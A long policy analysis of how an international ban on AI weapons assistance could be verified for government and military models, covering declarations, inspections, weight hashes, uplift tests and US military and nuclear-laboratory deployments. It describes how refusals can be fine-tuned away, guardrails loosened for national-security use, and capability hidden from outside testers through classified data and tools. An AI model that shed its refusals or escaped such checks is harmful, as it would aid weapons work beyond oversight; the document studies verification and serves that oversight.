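# Government and military AI models outside the verification of bans on AI weapons assistance

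## What a ban on AI weapons assistance would ask of governments

Under a proposed international ban on AI weapons assistance, states would agree that no AI model may help anyone build or use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, or carry out severe cyberattacks. No state has adopted such a ban, and how one state could verify that another complies remains an open question. Outsiders can at least query the many AI models that companies offer to the public. Defence ministries, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories also run models that nobody outside can query, and the ban would have to cover these too.

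### What counts as weapons assistance

Weapons assistance means help from an AI model that makes someone better able to do one of the things on that list. Working out why someone's synthesis keeps failing meets this definition. Repeating a textbook paragraph on nerve agents doesn't, because the reader could have learned about as much from the textbook.

So any test has to be a comparison. In uplift studies, researchers have some people attempt a task alone and others attempt it with the model, then measure the difference to find what the model contributed. Experts recommended this design, with a further comparison in which the AI does the whole task, in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the record of a closed meeting in London in December 2025. They were considering manipulation of the public, but the same comparison fits weapons. Uplift also depends on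 who is using the model. A novice gains from patient explanation, while an experienced weapons designer may gain nothing from that but a lot from a model that writes simulation code. Since the people who use a weapons laboratory's model are not novices, a test on novices could entirely miss the kind of help the model gives them.

(Autonomous weapons are a separate subject. A model that steers a drone or picks a target is part of a weapon; weapons assistance is knowledge or labour that a model supplies to people who want to make or use one.)

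A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, at a small fraction of the original cost. Refusal is the trained behavior of declining dangerous requests, and someone who has the weights can often remove it by fine-tuning. A classified network is a government computer network, separate from the public internet, that only people with a security clearance may use. A developer whose model runs on one may never see what users ask it.

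A ministry can obtain a company's model weights, fine-tune them on secret data, remove the refusals and install the result where no outsider can reach it. The ministry's model may still carry the public product's name, but for the purposes of a ban on weapons assistance it is a different model, and testing the public one provides little information about it.

### A rule for companies and a rule for states

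A government that doesn't want its AI companies to help with weapons can pass a law, appoint a regulator and fine anyone who breaks the law. Many developers have already published their own limits, in documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Participants at the London meeting thought one of regulators' main jobs should be to check whether companies keep to these limits.

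No regulator has the authority over states that a domestic regulator has over companies. A treaty binds a state because the state consented to it, and if the state cheats, the other parties can expose it, protest, impose sanctions or withdraw. Verification therefore matters much more between states than within one. A government that suspects another state's ministry can demand to see only what the treaty gives it a right to see, whereas a domestic regulator can demand the files of a company it suspects.

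A ban on AI weapons assistance would give each government two duties. The first would be to police the companies and laboratories on its territory, which is ordinary regulation plus international reporting. The second would be to make its own ministries and agencies comply, which means regulating itself. Domestic law helps little with the second duty because some AI laws, including the European Union's, exempt military and national-security uses. Rival governments would also have little reason to trust a government's assurances about its own compliance if they could not check them.

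### A verification cycle in four steps

Weapons treaties with serious verification, such as the one on chemical weapons, rely on a four-step routine of declaring, checking, inspecting and judging. Nobody operates such a routine for AI weapons assistance. To see how one might work, imagine a state called Marova with four AI models. A company offers a chatbot to the public. A university runs a model that predicts how molecules behave. A software firm sells a model that writes and repairs code. The fourth belongs to the defence ministry, which bought the weights of the coding model, fine-tuned them on records of past network intrusions, trained away the refusals and put the result on a classified network. A small team uses it to look for security flaws in Marova's own military systems.

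Marova starts by filing a national declaration, a formal statement to the other parties of what it holds and does. For each model, the declaration might give the operator, the location of the weights, the hardware and the results of weapons-related tests. If the other parties accept Marova's first declaration, it can serve as the baseline for reading every later one. Marova lists its three civilian models. Whether it must also list the fourth depends on the wording of the treaty. It must if the treaty covers "all models", but not if the treaty covers only models "available to the public" or adds the words "except for national security".

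The other parties then check from outside whether Marova's declaration is correct, meaning that what it declared is true, and complete, meaning that it declared everything it had to. Correctness is easier to check. Testers can open accounts with the chatbot and the coding model, put several hundred dangerous questions to each and count the refusals, and they can ask the university for access to the third model. No equivalent test exists for completeness. Analysts can study chip purchases, electricity use, job advertisements and the software firm's government contracts, and they might still miss a fine-tuned copy on a rack or two of servers inside a military base.

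Inspection is the third step. At the software firm, inspectors could compute a hash of the weights, a short string of characters that in practice changes if even one number in the files changes, and compare it with the hash in the declaration. A match would show that these are the files Marova declared, but not that Marova has no others. The inspectors could also run their test questions on the model directly, without the filters that the firm places between it and the public. Both procedures would be technically the same at the defence ministry, but carrying them out there could expose the building, the network and the intrusion records in the training data, which Marova has legitimate reasons to hide whether or not it is breaking the rule.

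Finally somebody has to judge, either a treaty body or each party for itself. Suppose the three civilian models pass. The verdict on Marova then turns on what happened to the fourth:

1. The treaty exempted the military model and Marova lawfully left it out. The judges find Marova compliant, and their finding rests on three models out of four.
2. The treaty covered the military model and Marova hid it. The judges have the same three clean entries in front of them and reach the same finding.
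3. Marova declared the model and then turned the inspectors away at the ministry's gate. The judges cannot say either way.
4. Marova declared the model and let the inspectors test it. It writes working attack code, because that is how the team finds holes. Marova replies that this is defence and therefore a permitted purpose, meaning a use that the treaty allows although the same knowledge could serve a banned one. The judges have to decide whether they believe it.

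Cases 1 and 2 produce identical paperwork, so a foreign government that reads only the declaration cannot tell the lawful case from the violation.

The cycle then starts again. It would probably have to repeat more often for AI than for missiles or chemical stockpiles, since a ministry could fine-tune a new model from a declared one after one annual filing and delete it before the next.

### What exists in December 2026

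None of the main international commitments on AI would require Marova to take even the first step for its military model, though they differ in whom they bind and how close they come to requiring it.

Campaigners are the most explicit supporters of a ban. In September 2025, ahead of the UN General Assembly, The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The call asked governments to work together on enforceable limits for AI applications, capabilities and behaviours that pose unacceptable risks. It is not binding and creates no checks. At the London meeting that December, 76 experts from 16 countries, some of them from national AI safety institutes and leading AI companies, identified seven areas for such limits, including offensive cyber capabilities and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Future Society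 notes that the participants did not fully agree on the specific limits. In their session on loss of control over AI, participants listed national-security exemptions as an obstacle, because they expected governments and companies to avoid the limits by citing national security and offering superficial human oversight.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of promises by companies. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026).) Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the last of which appears as SpaceX in later announcements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

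- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

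The outside auditor provides a check that a ban on weapons assistance could build on. But each company hires its own auditor, and the findings go to the company's board, not to another government. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism.

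Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies later set dates for their pledges. In early December they agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board-level compliance review by the same day. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline to finish.

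The accord places duties on companies that train and deploy frontier models (the most capable ones). A ministry that builds its own model, or alters a copy of a company's, has made no commitment under the accord. In Marova's case, the software firm's auditor might examine the coding model thoroughly and never learn what the defence ministry did with the weights.

The United States and China, whose participation in a ban would matter most, have so far agreed to talk about AI. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with an exchange due by November. The Chinese government described the outcome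 more loosely, saying the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that none of this amounts to arms control, because it includes no enforcement or verification and restrains neither side. Lonergan would class the arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so lower the risk of accidental escalation. That seems right, and their reach over government models is limited in the same way. An accident with a military model might well be reportable through the channel, but the report would come after the event, and only if the government concerned chose to make it.

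It is doubtful that anything firmer will follow. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, reports that US policymakers want to extend the American lead over China to as much as two years before they negotiate. Some estimates put that lead at six to twelve months. Mahmood adds that every past bilateral agreement on strategic arms was made either between equals or after one side had concluded that it could not win. This is a stronger argument against general limits on AI than against a ban on weapons assistance, because under such a ban the leading state could keep its lead and would have to give up only one kind of help from its models. Cyberattack is the likely exception, because militaries want that help from their own models.

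Trump and Xi made the commitment that comes closest to covering military models when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and Bessent mentioned no means of checking it.

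Unlike the accord, the commitment Bessent described concerns what governments do with their own AI, but it is about who decides to use force. A weapons scientist could keep asking a ministry's model for help with a new chemical agent without either side breaking that commitment, because a human would be fully involved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

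## What counts as a government-internal AI model

A government-internal AI model is one that a state body built, altered or deployed for its own use and has not released to the public. Marova's defence ministry retrained its coding model, removed the refusals and put the result on a classified network. Real governments often do only one of these things, or pay a company to do it, and the resulting models still count. Government-internal models vary in how much they differ from models that outsiders can test, and in who could give the weights to an inspector.

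Six cases cover most of what is publicly known. In the last column of the table, we assume that a national declaration lists only publicly released models.

| Case | What changes technically | Who holds the weights | Does the list include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model hosted unchanged on a classified network | The servers, and often the filters around the model | The vendor or its cloud partner; the agency, if the weights are open | The model, but not the military copy |
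| Vendor's variant with fewer refusals | The weights, the filters or both | Usually the vendor | Only the public version |
| Model fine-tuned on secret data | The weights, which absorb some of the data | The agency, or a vendor with cleared staff | Only the public version |
| Unchanged model connected to secret documents or tools | What the model can read and do | The vendor or the agency | The model, but not its connections |
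| Model that an agency trained from scratch | Everything | The agency | No |
| Company's unreleased model lent to an agency | Possibly nothing | Usually the company | Not until the company releases it |

The unchanged hosted model is the borderline case because anyone can use the same weights elsewhere. It belongs in the table because outsiders cannot query the military copy to check that it is still unchanged.

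Most of the known examples are American. US contracts, lawsuits and trade journalism leave a public record, whereas China and Russia publish much less.

### Commercial models on classified networks

Hosting a model on a classified network means putting a copy on approved servers where cleared users can query it. The weights stay the same, but the software around them may change. A public chatbot usually runs with classifiers, smaller models that screen requests and answers, and the vendor and the agency have to decide which of these to keep.

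With open weights, an agency can do all this without a vendor. In October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, US Army analysts used T0, a small open model, to summarise and sort documents on classified networks during a large field experiment. Ruiz and Sell (2024) write in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* that this episode first showed their team how a model fine-tuned for the Army could help its analysts.

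The most capable commercial models came later. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

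The companies were to brief the Pentagon on how their best models performed. The Pentagon could in turn give them test datasets built for military uses and brief them on missions and threats, partly to inform what they developed and released. So the distinction between a commercial model and a military one can become unclear before anyone puts the model on a classified server.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, with Oracle joining a few hours later. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which hold information classified as secret, and Impact Level 7, an informal name for systems with the tightest classification. The Pentagon gave no dollar amounts or start dates, and some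 of the companies were still finalising terms. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that it was also unclear which products the agreements covered, so someone drafting the American entry in a declaration from these announcements could have listed the eight companies but not the models.

Who holds the weights probably varies among the eight. OpenAI had signed its own classified-network agreement in February, and its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which the company runs the safety filters itself and keeps cleared staff involved. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Nvidia has published open models and Reflection is building them, and the Pentagon can keep its own copy of a model with open weights. The department also wants to be able to work on the systems it buys. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands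 Are Needed* discusses August 2025 guidance on securing the rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems throughout their life. An agency with broad rights to upgrade a system may be able to alter a model without asking the vendor again.

Even the vendor may not know how a military uses its model. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike on the first day of the Iran war, he did not know, according to The Intercept. If OpenAI's arrangement works as described, it should let the company see more of how its models are used, but the section on system oversight in its amended contract is entirely redacted.

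France has a similar arrangement with a domestic supplier. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that publishes the weights of many of its models. The agreement is meant to give French forces access to Mistral's AI on infrastructure under French control. A French declaration could list every model Mistral has released without revealing anything about the ministry's copies.

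### How quickly a military can change models

Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the commercial model most firmly established on US classified networks, where it ran as part of Maven, a military software toolkit from Palantir. Anthropic then refused to extend its contract to classified networks unless Claude's use for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons was banned. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported in March that President Trump had given the military six months to phase Claude out.

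The replacement took about that long. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September. The Maven work had moved months earlier, and Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of September, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

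The Pentagon had used two different laws against Anthropic, and the lawsuits ran in parallel. A federal judge in California ruled for the company in August, and an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The pace of the change matters more for verification than who wins in court. A truthful American declaration filed in January 2026 would have named Claude as the main commercial model on classified networks. By September it would have been badly out of date, even though nobody had cheated.

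### Variants that refuse less

A vendor can make a model refuse less by training it further on examples in which it answers requests that the public version declines, which changes the weights. The vendor can also loosen the filters without changing the weights. An inspector who compared hashes of the weights would notice the retraining but miss the loosened filters.

In February 2026 the US military was pressing AI companies, in general terms, to bring their tools to classified networks with fewer limits on users, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*. Whether the military also obtained a model built to refuse fewer requests is disputed.

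The dispute concerns one version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003. It requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models designed for national-security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on 6 February 2026, indicating that OpenAI accepted a version numbered P00003 that day.

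OpenAI denies that it ever agreed to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the Pentagon had proposed the wording in an earlier draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the executed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. But a Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon had first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed and executed contract. Hours later the lawyer asked the outlet to disregard that answer, and days later said that the document was not the final version. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the papers it received carried a draft marking. (The outlet has its own quarrel with OpenAI, which it is suing over copyright.)

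The correct version of P00003 was still missing when The Intercept published. A later version, signed on 27 February, keeps the heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

Even if OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon asked for such a model, and the surviving heading suggests that OpenAI is supplying some kind of national security model. What that model refuses is unknown. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. She may be right, but the released text does not establish it. The public ChatGPT declines to rank targets for a drone strike, and a military customer might want that refusal removed but still accept a refusal to design a nerve agent. Verifying a ban on weapons assistance would therefore require refusal rates broken down by subject, since an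 overall rate would be close to useless.

OpenAI has said publicly that it gives the Pentagon no "guardrails off" models. It also says that other AI companies have reduced or removed safety guardrails in national-security deployments and rely mainly on usage policies. OpenAI competes with these companies and doesn't name them, so its claim is weak evidence about any particular one. Still, it would be surprising if no model with reduced or removed guardrails existed anywhere.

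Some military versions have public names. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* describes the product, ChatGPT Mil, alongside xAI's Grok for Government. Vincent calls these models "government-tuned", which could mean anything from different standing instructions to retrained weights, so a declaration form would need a question about how each model was modified.

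### Training on government data

Fine-tuning a model on a document adjusts the model's weights, and some of the document's content stays in them. If the document is secret, the weights therefore become secret too. A document supplied only as input leaves the weights unchanged and is gone after the session.

Ruiz and Sell, who work at an Army research centre, show how little this can take. They built three generations of a model called TRACLM from open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Their source text was more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications, about 80 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For the third generation, they used another open model to turn this text into roughly 500,000 questions and answers, mixed in about 300,000 general ones, and trained on a workstation with four Nvidia A100 chips. The final training run took 26 hours, or close to 72 including the time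 to write the questions.

TRACLM dealt with Army doctrine, not weapons of mass destruction, and was tiny by 2026 standards. But the procedure would be the same with a secret archive in place of the manuals. Ruiz and Sell expected hardware needs to keep falling until any defence organisation could make its own models on demand, and they pointed to a method that already allowed 70-billion-parameter models to be fine-tuned on consumer-grade graphics chips. They also noted that when the Army hosts and controls its own models, there is less risk of classified material leaking into a company's systems. That control also means that the vendor can't serve as a witness.

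In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then the companies' language models could be used on such data but not trained on it. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of the model would be trained in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. The Pentagon would first test the method on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. A defence official expected the training to make the models more accurate in certain tasks, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*.

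Apparently no one has publicly announced since then that the classified training has begun. The military products of August 2026 are for unclassified work, so they don't show whether it has. It is also unclear who would own the trained weights, as opposed to the data, and an inspector would need to know that before starting an inspection.

Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, pointed out that if the whole department shared one such model, staff could get information from it that they are not cleared to see. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* presents this as a secrecy problem, but it would also be a way for the model to pass weapons knowledge to people who did not have it.

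Training from scratch is the rarest case, at least for language models, because of the cost. Ruiz and Sell estimate that even a small modern language model needs trillions of tokens of text, more than ten thousand times what they got from the Army publications. A specialised scientific model can be much smaller, so an agency might well build one itself. The nuclear weapons laboratories have the computers and the data to do so.

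Israel has the best-known language model from an intelligence service. In March 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the military's signals-intelligence unit, had been building one from a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian communications. The model would not count as trained from scratch if the unit started with someone else's open model. Either way, it would not appear on a list of released models. Using it for surveillance would not in itself breach a ban on weapons assistance, but foreign governments would have to rely on Israel's assurance that the model is useful only for surveillance.

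### Asset gain

An agency can also give the model access to secret material without changing the weights. In the simplest setup, a search program finds passages in an archive that relate to the user's question and adds them to the model's input, so the model can use them in its answer. The agency can also add tools. The model then writes a command, another program executes it (running a simulation, say, or attacking a practice network), and the output returns to the model as new input, so the model can try again if the first attempt fails.

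In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the term "asset gain" for the increase in capability when someone combines a model with special assets that its original developers and testers do not have. Their examples include government expertise in nuclear physics, specialised hardware, and classified data such as undisclosed software flaws or non-public records on pathogens. The paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, presents asset gain as one of several ways a model becomes more capable without any advance in the model itself.

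Suppose outside testers ask Marova's public coding model to break into a fully updated server, and it fails every time. Inside the defence ministry, the same model can search a list of undisclosed flaws, so it only has to pick one that fits and write the code to exploit it, which is far easier. The testers reported their result honestly and the hash of the weights matches the declaration, but the ministry still has a system that can help with severe cyberattacks.

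The testers cannot simply add a safety margin, because nobody outside knows how large the gain is. Goemans and colleagues make the same point, but they cite earlier research as an indication of what might be possible. It found that specialised datasets could improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. This shows that data can matter enormously in some tasks, but not how much a particular weapons archive would improve a particular model.

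They find it somewhat reassuring that few actors hold such assets. That is fair for a regulator worried about what criminals might do with a chatbot, but it offers no reassurance under a ban between states, because those few actors are the governments whose compliance is in question.

Tests of the public version can still show which models deserve attention first, because a model that reasons badly about chemistry will probably make poor use of a secret chemistry archive. Many government deployments may also offer no gain over the public product, and government versions can even be less useful. An official with access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) or connect the AI to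 an inbox.

Not every asset gain amounts to weapons assistance. If a weapons designer asks a model a question and it returns a report from the designer's own laboratory, it has only served as a search engine. Testers should measure assistance by comparing staff who have both the laboratory's archive and the model with staff who have only the archive, so they would need access to both. The model is most likely to assist when it connects material that no single person has read, or does work for which the laboratory lacks people. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national-security authorities on better tests, but warn that the results would be hard to generalise because each set of restricted assets is so distinctive. Between rival states, this proposal would also mean that the government under inspection helps design the tests.

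### Unreleased models on loan

Sometimes an agency gets a model before the public does. In May 2026, Breaking Defense wrote that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos, a model with a reputation for strong cyber capabilities that was not yet publicly available. The administration was trying to ban Anthropic from government work at the time. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that, on the day the Pentagon announced its agreements with other companies, Emil Michael said Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk but described Mythos as "a separate national security moment". So a public ban on a vendor is poor evidence that an intelligence agency has stopped using the vendor's models.

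Contracts with the wider military are not a much better guide. OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under the February agreement and would need a new agreement to do so. The published terms would not show whether they have since signed one.

A model that a company lends to a government agency before release may be identical to the one it later sells. But the agency may have months with a capability that no outside tester has seen, and cyber capability is most useful while defenders lack it. The developer, however, knows that the model exists and usually knows who has access to it. A treaty could therefore cover loans by requiring developers to declare every model above some level of capability, whether or not it has been released. This requirement would not cover a copy that an agency had downloaded and altered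 for itself.

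## AI models at the nuclear weapons laboratories

Three laboratories design and maintain the United States' nuclear warheads: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. They work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Department of Energy. Much of what their staff handle is Restricted Data, the legal category for secret information on nuclear weapons design and on special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), including its use. The AI models these laboratories run are among the government models that most directly raise the question of weapons assistance, and they would be among the hardest to show to a foreign inspector.

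The laboratories have disclosed a fair amount, but accounts of these disclosures often don't distinguish between running a finished model on secret data, training a model on such data, and planning to do either. Only training puts secrets into the model's weights, so an inspector's copy of those weights could reveal a warhead design.

### Commercial models on secret data

Venado is a Los Alamos supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia "superchips", each pairing an ordinary processor with an AI chip. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* sets out an agreement to put one of the company's o-series models on the machine for researchers from all three laboratories. These are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. In May 2025 OpenAI staff arrived under armed guard with the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases,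 according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3 was running on Venado and that the machine had moved to a classified network. Its work there would include studies of how plutonium ages and of guardrails against biological threats. NNSA (2025) published nearly the same text but wrote "o-series" instead of o3. The less specific name is fine in a press release, but a national declaration would need to give the other parties the exact version.

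Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on the model. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, hoped that AI would help staff find weapon components that are cheaper, easier and safer to make. So the laboratory wants AI to help with the weapons themselves as well as the related paperwork.

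Vox also describes the records of more than 1,000 past US nuclear tests as training data for AI, which, taken literally, would mean training on secret data. This is weak evidence that anyone has trained a language model on these records, because the passage goes on to discuss simulations of how a weapon responds to stress, and Los Alamos announced that it was running o3, not retraining it. The description may well be true of small physics models.

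Los Alamos has also connected language models to its archive. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes Terrier, a chatbot on the laboratory's classified network that searches more than two million documents from eight decades of weapons work. Software first turns old typescripts into digital text. Language models then summarise each document and pick out keywords, which go into a "knowledge graph", a map of weapons concepts and their links that weapons experts can review. Terrier responds to a question with results from the relevant documents, and users can ask follow-up questions. The programme's manager, Tiffany Clendenin, estimates that a human would have needed about 2,000 years to catalogue and index the collection.

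Terrier is a search tool whose language models were not trained on the archive, which makes access easier to control. Bartman reports that the team had to make sure users have both the clearance and the need to know before they see certain files. Such checks are feasible as long as the files stay separate from the models' weights.

It also complicates any comparison with staff who have the archive but no model, because people can't make much use of two million badly indexed documents. Finding the right report in a collection this size may be most of the help anyone needs.

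The laboratories' first finished product of this kind is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. NNSA (2026) reported two successful tests in May 2026, in which staff dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet over Utah. The designers used Venado and El Capitan, Livermore's largest supercomputer, and NNSA says the work was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing.

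Those figures are weak evidence of what the AI contributed, because the team also used 3D printing, which cuts time and cost by itself, and no second team built the same vehicle with the printers but without the model. Still, the agency sees the project as a precedent for weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* presents it as a sign that engineers may one day create new weapons systems with far less time and money.

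Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, says in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026) that the model was a frontier commercial model that the laboratories ran under licence, with its guardrails "specially configured for national security use cases". They loaded it onto air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks. OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that their contract calls for a model that rarely refuses, but Williams has publicly confirmed that a commercial model at the weapons laboratories has different guardrails from the ones ordinary customers get. It is unclear from his phrase whether the vendor changed the filters or the weights, and which refusals remain.

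### Training one model at three laboratories

The laboratories' secrecy rules also restrict what they can share with each other. Each holds data that it cannot easily send to the other two, and commercial models answer NNSA's specialised questions poorly because they have never seen such data. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, from December 2025, describes the attempted solution, a prototype called Chandler. Staff at Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore built it by federated training, in which the model travels between sites and the data stay put. One round goes like this:

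1. A central server sends every laboratory the same set of weights.
2. Each laboratory trains its copy on its own data, which changes the weights a little differently at each site.
3. Each laboratory sends its new weights, but none of its data, back to the server.
4. The server averages the three sets into one.
5. The server sends out the average, and the next round begins.

In the standard method, called federated averaging, a laboratory with more data has more influence on the average. For any single number in the weights, called a parameter, the server computes

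$$w = \frac{n_1}{n}w_1 + \frac{n_2}{n}w_2 + \frac{n_3}{n}w_3$$

Here $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are the values of one parameter that the three laboratories send back, $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ are the amounts of data they trained on, and $n$ is the total. Suppose the values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the laboratories hold a quarter, a quarter and half of the data. The new value is 0.05 + 0.125 + 0.4 = 0.575. A plain average would give 0.5. The weighted result is higher because the third laboratory, which sent the highest value, has the most data. The server does the same for every other parameter.

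*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson 2026) describes the experiments, which started from Meta's open Llama 3 models with about 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. As a test, the team trained these models further on about 2 billion tokens of public scientific preprints, split evenly between the laboratories. All the preprints were newer than Llama's original training data. Eight rounds of federated training with the 8-billion-parameter model took 28 hours. Training on all the text in one place took 45 hours, and training on Sandia's third alone took 15.

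A separate civilian experiment gives better evidence that averaging combines knowledge from different sites. In *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026), four Energy Department supercomputers each received a different branch of a public chemistry dataset. Over eight rounds, the shared model's error on test questions fell from 1.39 to 0.37 on a standard scale, and it did better than any model trained at one site alone. If weapons data behave like chemistry data, a federated model could contain knowledge that no single laboratory has.

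It is not entirely clear whether the laboratories have already trained models on classified data. Sandia Lab News treated this as a future task, quoting Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in an NNSA office, as saying the agency was "going to need" the ability to train models on its classified datasets. Carlson lists a second dataset of "actual data from three labs", with about 150 million tokens from Sandia in the initial set, but does not give its classification. Kotevska and colleagues report that the laboratories moved the workflow to larger classified machines, including El Capitan, and used it to train models on "proprietary data" from all three sites. Their appendix mentions a "classified portion" of the work that nobody outside NNSA's facilities can reproduce.

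By September 2026 the laboratories had most likely trained at least one model on some classified data. This is an inference, because "proprietary" can cover data that are sensitive but unclassified, and a classified machine can process unclassified files. The evidence also does not show that Chandler, the 2025 prototype, ever processed a classified document.

Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* describes models for "ND applications", which presumably means nuclear deterrence. It expresses the hope that the project will shorten modernisation cycles, which now last more than a decade.

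Federated training would make a declaration harder to write. In eight rounds, three laboratories produce 24 local versions of the model and eight averaged ones, each with a different hash. The finished model can be stored at all three sites. A treaty would have to specify which of these versions a state must declare, or the declaration would be out of date within a day.

### When the weights themselves are secret

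Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it and whatever sources they used. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Other information normally becomes secret only after US officials decide to classify it.

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that if a model's weights contain nuclear weapons information that a user could extract, the weights, or at least the part that holds the information, may be born secret. If a developer could reliably stop the model from revealing the information, perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

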